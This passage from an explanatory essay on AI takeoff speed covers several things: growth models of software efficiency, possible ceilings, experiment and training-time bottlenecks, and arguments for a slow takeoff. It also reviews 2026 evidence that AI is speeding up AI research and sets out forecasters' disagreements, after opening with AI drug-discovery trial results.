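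The laboratory still had to make and test the proteins to learn which 35 worked, and attaching to a target is only an early step toward curing a disease. The later steps depend more on missing information. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs discovered with AI passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety, 80% to 90% of the time, well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug helps patients, about 40% passed, roughly the same as for other drugs.

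The second figure is based on few drugs, so it may change. But the difference makes sense, because chemists have a lot of data on which molecules are poisonous or break down too fast, and AI can learn from it. Often nobody has measured whether blocking a particular protein will slow a disease in people.

Trials in people are also noisy. A 2025 report in *Nature Medicine* described a 12-week trial of the drug rentosertib in 71 patients with a fatal lung disease. The company Insilico Medicine had used AI to find both the drug's target and the molecule. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 who took the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres among the 17 who took a placebo. The result is promising, but the margins of error imply that the difference is slightly less than two standard errors. More intelligent analysis of the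 same 71 patients couldn't remove much of that uncertainty.

The formula for training runs also applies to clinical trials. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works four times as well can be tested on a sixteenth as many patients. Amodei argues that trials are slow in large part because they test drugs that barely work, and he cites the covid vaccines as an example of how quickly a treatment can be approved when its benefit is large. If AI finds drugs with larger effects, trials could become much shorter without any change in the rules.

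A stronger drug doesn't make rare side effects easier to find, though. A trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one patient in 1,000. If the harm takes ten years to appear, researchers have to wait ten years or find an earlier sign that reliably predicts it. Showing that the sign is reliable also takes long-term data, so AI can save the most time where hospitals already have years of such data.

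## What a ceiling would do to takeoff speed

AI developers can improve their software without waiting for drug trials, so slow progress in medicine needn't slow a takeoff. A ceiling would slow takeoff only if it affected AI research itself. One way to study this is with a growth model that tracks software efficiency, which is how much useful work AI systems can do on a fixed set of chips. Efficiency doubles if better software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, or if it improves each AI researcher by an amount worth as much as doubling their number.

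### The growth model, step by step

Returns to research, written r, are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If S is efficiency, E is all the research done so far and c is a constant, then

S = c·E^r.

To double S, researchers have to multiply E by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. If r is 1, for example, each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, because researchers find the easiest improvements first.

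Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Each doubling of efficiency then also doubles the amount of research that the AI does in a month. So the time each doubling takes, compared with the last, is

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Its first two papers double efficiency, so two AIs can then run. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows even though more AIs are working. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half. If that pattern continued, efficiency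 would become infinite after eight months, which is impossible, so r has to fall at some point.

The following times assume that the first doubling takes six months:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Three doublings (8 times) | Ten doublings (1,024 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 13 months | 20 months |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 16 months | 35 months |
| 1 | 1 | 18 months | 60 months |
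| 0.8 | 1.19 | 22 months | 148 months |
| 0.5 | 2 | 42 months | over 500 years |

Forethought's rough estimate is that efficiency took six months to double in early 2025, when people did most of the research. It guesses that the first doubling after full automation might take only a month or two, because AI would supply far more research labour than people do. If that doubling took one month, all the times in the table would be a sixth as long, and ten doublings at r = 1.25 would take about six months.

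### Adding a ceiling three doublings away

Suppose software can never become more than eight times as efficient as it is when AI takes over the research. In the simplest case, r stays at 1.25 until software reaches this ceiling. The first three doublings still take 16 months, and then progress stops. Observers could not detect the ceiling from the pace of progress during those 16 months.

The returns would probably fall more gradually than this. At the ceiling r must be zero, because no amount of research can improve the software any further. One simple assumption is that

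r = 1.25 × (1 − S/K),

where S starts at 1 and K is the ceiling. These are the months it takes to reach several levels of efficiency:

| Efficiency | No ceiling | Ceiling at 8 times | Ceiling at 1,024 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.0 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| 4 times | 11.2 | 18.5 | 11.3 |
| 7 times | 14.9 | 53 | 15.0 |

With a ceiling three doublings away, the first doubling takes about seven weeks longer than it would without one, and the second takes twice as long. With a ceiling ten doublings away, the first three doublings together take only about two days longer. A ceiling therefore hardly affects the early pace of growth unless it is very close.

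Even an eightfold gain could matter a great deal, since it would take a company from the equivalent of 100,000 top researchers to the equivalent of 800,000. The starting number is uncertain, though. Forethought expects that a company able to train the first fully automated researchers could run millions of copies, but it also considers that each copy might need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. In that case, ten million copies would do only as much as a few thousand people.

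### Where r comes from

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, Forethought reports that the typical kind of computer algorithm improved by about 28% a year on large problems. The numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates, a crude measure of effort, grew by about 7% a year. That would make r about 4, although Forethought warns against giving this figure much weight.

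Forethought relies more on Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition, where r is about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints), 1.6 for reducing the practice that game-playing programs need, and 3.5 for solving logic puzzles like 3-SAT.

These estimates measure how much less computing power a task needs, but not what AI becomes able to do for the first time. They also leave out gains from better prompts and better software around the model, which multiply the gains from better training. Forethought raises its estimate to between 1 and 4 to allow for these omissions, then lowers it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers had more and more chips while they made these improvements. Both adjustments are judgments. In a later model, also from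 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

The range of 0.5 to 2 for r allows both a runaway takeoff and a very slow one. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 20 months when r is 2 and more than 500 years when r is 0.5. The time for the first three doublings depends much less on r, ranging from 13 to 42 months.

### How far away is the limit?

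In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that better software could make AI training about ten trillion times as efficient. They start with the human brain, which they say performs about 10²⁴ calculations while a person grows up and learns. They assume that training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take about 10²⁹. If each calculation in that training were as useful as one in the brain, software that learned as efficiently as a person would need only a hundred-thousandth of the computing power.

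Davidson and colleagues then argue that the brain is well below the physical limit. People spend little of their lives in focused study, they have to share ideas through language, and evolution found the brain's design by blind search. They guess that these factors leave room for a further improvement of ten thousand to a trillion times. The total improvement is between a billion and 100,000 trillion times. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is ten trillion, or about 43 doublings.

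This estimate is very rough, as they acknowledge, because nobody knows how to compare a calculation in a brain with one on a chip. The figure for the brain also covers only learning during one lifetime, although a baby starts with abilities that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce. If AI has to learn those from scratch, it may never learn with as little computation as a child does.

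But the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a billion and still leave room for 13 doublings. If the ceiling were only three doublings away, software could never close more than a factor of eight of the apparent 100,000-fold gap between AI and people. That could be true if the comparison with the brain is badly misleading, but there is no positive evidence that the ceiling is so close.

Evolution faced limits on intelligence that AI doesn't. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and the brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy, whereas a data centre can be as large as its owner can afford and use as much power as a city. This weakens one argument for a nearby ceiling, which is that intelligence was so useful to our ancestors that evolution should have kept increasing it until further gains were hardly possible.

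A ceiling on software wouldn't necessarily stop AI from improving, because chips could improve too. Davidson and colleagues report that present chip designs could become about 200 times as energy-efficient, and that the physical limit for ordinary computing is roughly a million times today's efficiency. Building more chips and power stations could multiply computing power by about another 100,000 without using energy from space. These improvements need factories, so after software reached its ceiling, takeoff would slow to the pace at which people and robots could build those factories.

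None of this shows how much extra efficiency would help with a particular task. Forty-three doublings would not help anyone predict a fair coin toss, but they could let AI researchers find many better training methods, if those methods exist and experiments can reveal them.

### Experiments may be the tighter limit

In the growth model, doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the amount of research. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and the number of chips is fixed. If ten researchers share one cluster that is always busy, adding ten more may mainly make the queue longer.

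Economists often represent this kind of dependence with a formula in which output is the square root of the product of labour and equipment. Four times as many researchers with the same equipment would do only twice as much research. In the growth model, each doubling would take 2^(1/r − ½) times as long as the last instead of 2^(1/r − 1), so progress would accelerate only if r were above 2. At r = 1.25, the first three doublings would take 22 months instead of 16, and all ten would take 182 months instead of 35. The shortage of chips would therefore be a much bigger obstacle than a ceiling ten doublings away.

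More efficient software can ease the shortage. If training a given model takes half as much computing power as before, researchers can run twice as many experiments of that size. If experiments at that size stayed just as useful, the original formula would apply again and ten doublings would take 35 months. But if an idea has to work on the largest models, researchers have to test it on ever larger ones, so they can't use the computing power they save to run more experiments.

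Forethought gives several reasons to think researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results from models that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also find bugs before a run starts, stop a run as soon as the result is clear, and work on methods that need little training. But Forethought also notes that many past discoveries may have been easy only because new chips let people work at a scale nobody had tried before. With a fixed number of chips, those easy discoveries would run out. Forethought's range for r already allows for this problem, so reducing its estimate again with the square-root formula would count the problem twice.

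Unpredictability slows AI research mainly by increasing the number of experiments it needs. Suppose the typical improvement becomes half as large as researchers approach a ceiling. They then need twice as many improvements for the same progress, and each takes four times as many runs to distinguish from noise, so the total number of runs rises eightfold. This could make the shortage of chips much worse well before software reached the ceiling, though better experimental design would eliminate some of the extra runs.

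Training time is another obstacle. If each generation of AI has to finish a training run of several months before it can design the next one, thinking faster won't help much. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates how much such delays can matter with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and their number doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged only after a delay. With the same multiplication and no delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

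But training runs needn't stay the same length. Forethought points out that if researchers made training 30 times as efficient, they could make the next run a third as long and still get ten times as much from it. Repeating this would shorten the wait for each new generation. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay a runaway takeoff rather than prevent one, although nobody has shown that developers can keep shortening their runs while the models keep improving.

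### Three arguments for a slow takeoff

The comparison between designing machines and playing chess comes from the computer scientist Edward Felten, in a post for Princeton CITP. Chess programs improved for over 30 years while their computing power and the quality of their algorithms grew exponentially. Yet their strength on the standard rating scale rose in a nearly straight line. If designing AI works the same way, Felten says, the growth of intelligence I might follow

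dI/dt = log I.

An AI that went from 100 to 10,000 on this scale would be 100 times as intelligent but improve itself only twice as fast. After time T, its intelligence would be roughly T log T, which rises only slightly faster than a straight line.

This conclusion depends heavily on the scale. If we ignore draws, a gain of 100 rating points multiplies a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.8, whatever the player's starting rating. So if a program's rating rises in a straight line, its odds grow exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, but neither measures how much better the program has become at designing programs. The growth model avoids this problem because it measures software by how much research it can do, which determines how fast the software improves.

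In the growth model, straight-line growth corresponds to r = 0.5, because going from 2 to 4 takes twice as long as going from 1 to 2. Felten's equation predicts only slightly faster growth, so using it amounts to assuming that r is near the bottom of Forethought's range. That may be right, but it needs evidence. Epoch AI's central estimate of r for chess, Felten's own example, is 0.8, which suggests faster growth than the equation predicts, although progress would still slow over time.

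In a separate argument about the value of AI improvements, Felten notes that computing power has grown about ten-billion-fold over several decades without making people ten billion times happier, and that each doubling has improved health only a little. This is a good reason to expect the world to change more slowly than software does, but it doesn't show that software itself will improve slowly.

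Yudkowsky answers a more extreme version of the argument from diminishing returns, in which an AI does a million units of work on improving itself and gains only the natural logarithm of that work, or 13.8 units. If the AI adds these to the original million and tries again, its gain rises by only about 0.00001, so self-improvement stops almost immediately. This result again depends on the scale, because it assumes that the 13.8 units are added to a million. If each unit of gain instead made the AI 10% more productive, 13.8 units would almost quadruple its output.

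Yudkowsky replies that if each step in intelligence took exponentially more effort, evolution should have needed far longer to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans than from earlier apes to *Homo erectus*, but it didn't. People then invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge or speed up their own brains. An AI could make both kinds of improvement, so Yudkowsky expects it to progress much faster than people have.

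The evolutionary evidence is weak on its own, and Yudkowsky partly concedes this by calling this version of it "incredibly oversimplified". The number of years evolution took is a poor measure of effort, because populations and the selection pressure on them changed. The evidence also covers intelligence only up to the human level, so it can't show whether there is a ceiling just above that. It does count against the idea that returns were already collapsing as human intelligence evolved.

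Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes the argument that is closest to one about environmental entropy. Benthall starts with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the growth of intelligence equals the effort to improve it divided by the resistance to improvement. If effort rises with intelligence and resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But if resistance rises too, the formula becomes

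dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d).

As I grows, the right-hand side approaches a/c. If a is 2 and c is 1, intelligence eventually rises by about two units a year. This is straight-line growth again, equivalent to r = 0.5.

Benthall then asks how an AI could get better at prediction by changing only itself. It could calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are exact. It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It could start with better assumptions about the world, but without data it has no way to know which assumptions are better. More data would help, but it can't collect more just by rewriting its own program. Benthall concludes that self-modification alone can't produce an intelligence explosion, and that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who controls data and hardware.

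The conclusion about prediction is sound and agrees with the data processing inequality, but it doesn't show how far today's systems are from perfect calculation. AI can also collect the data that AI research needs by running experiments on computers. For AI research, the strength of Benthall's argument therefore depends on how many experiments the available chips can run. The argument is much stronger for an AI that tries to learn biology or politics by thinking alone.

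All three arguments are about whether improvement can keep accelerating, but a takeoff only has to carry AI well past human ability. In Forethought's model, if software efficiency first doubles in a month and r is only 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and software still becomes about 30 times as efficient within a year. Preventing a large and fairly rapid takeoff would require either a sharp fall in returns soon after AI could do all the research or too few chips to run the experiments.

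### How fast is AI research speeding up?

The best recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

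According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main published measurement is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. They were confident that growth in computing power for training didn't explain the speed-up, which Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) also reports.

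The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave speed-ups between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from other companies reduced the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the index had underestimated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

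Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but this is a broader measure than METR's. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and models have done worse on work that requires judgment. Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

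Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers for overall progress to double. Part of the earlier progress came from using more computing power, and that part hasn't sped up. If software provided between half and two thirds of earlier progress, it would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Under the square-root formula for labour and experiments, speeding up software progress that much takes four to nine times as much research labour.

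The remaining improvements are also harder to find after a year of faster progress, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar figure, about 12, but people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower.

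If Cotra is right, a tenfold increase in labour has made software progress at most about three times as fast. Returns to labour alone are then already diminishing steeply, but progress has still accelerated, as one would expect if experiments were an important bottleneck and software were far from a ceiling. If AI research had already reached a ceiling, the extra labour could not have sped up progress at all. But the tenfold estimate comes partly from assuming the square-root formula, so it can't also be evidence that the formula is correct.

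The speed-up doesn't yet show whether r is above 1. The growth model assumes full automation and a fixed supply of chips, but people still do part of the research and Anthropic keeps adding chips. Progress could also stay at its new pace after a single doubling. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. According to Lorica, this judgment covers the next year, which is too short to rule out a ceiling several doublings away.

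The next few measurements should be more informative. Cotra points out that AI has to help researchers more and more just to maintain the faster pace, because improvements keep getting harder to find. If its help keeps growing quickly but progress stays at about twice the old rate, either a lack of experiments or falling returns must be limiting progress. Comparing progress at companies with more and fewer chips per researcher could help show which.

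### Why forecasters disagree

Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Assuming that it compounds is close to assuming that r is above 1 and that experiments don't become a tighter bottleneck.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has moved towards the faster view. He had thought that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, from November 2026, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

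AI's recent proofs are evidence about ceilings because they showed that human ability was not the limit in mathematics. They are weaker evidence about fields where information is missing. Missing information holds back AI research less than medicine, so Patel's forecast for AI research is easier to support than the forecast for every field.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published the same month, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's main reasons for expecting long timelines, given in a 2025 essay, were that AI still lacked important abilities, such as staying coherent over long tasks, and that software progress depends on computing power for experiments as well as on research labour. The first reason concerns the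 time needed to reach full automation, and the second concerns the speed of progress afterwards. Neither requires a ceiling near human ability, so someone could agree with Erdil about 2040 and still expect AI to go far beyond people eventually.
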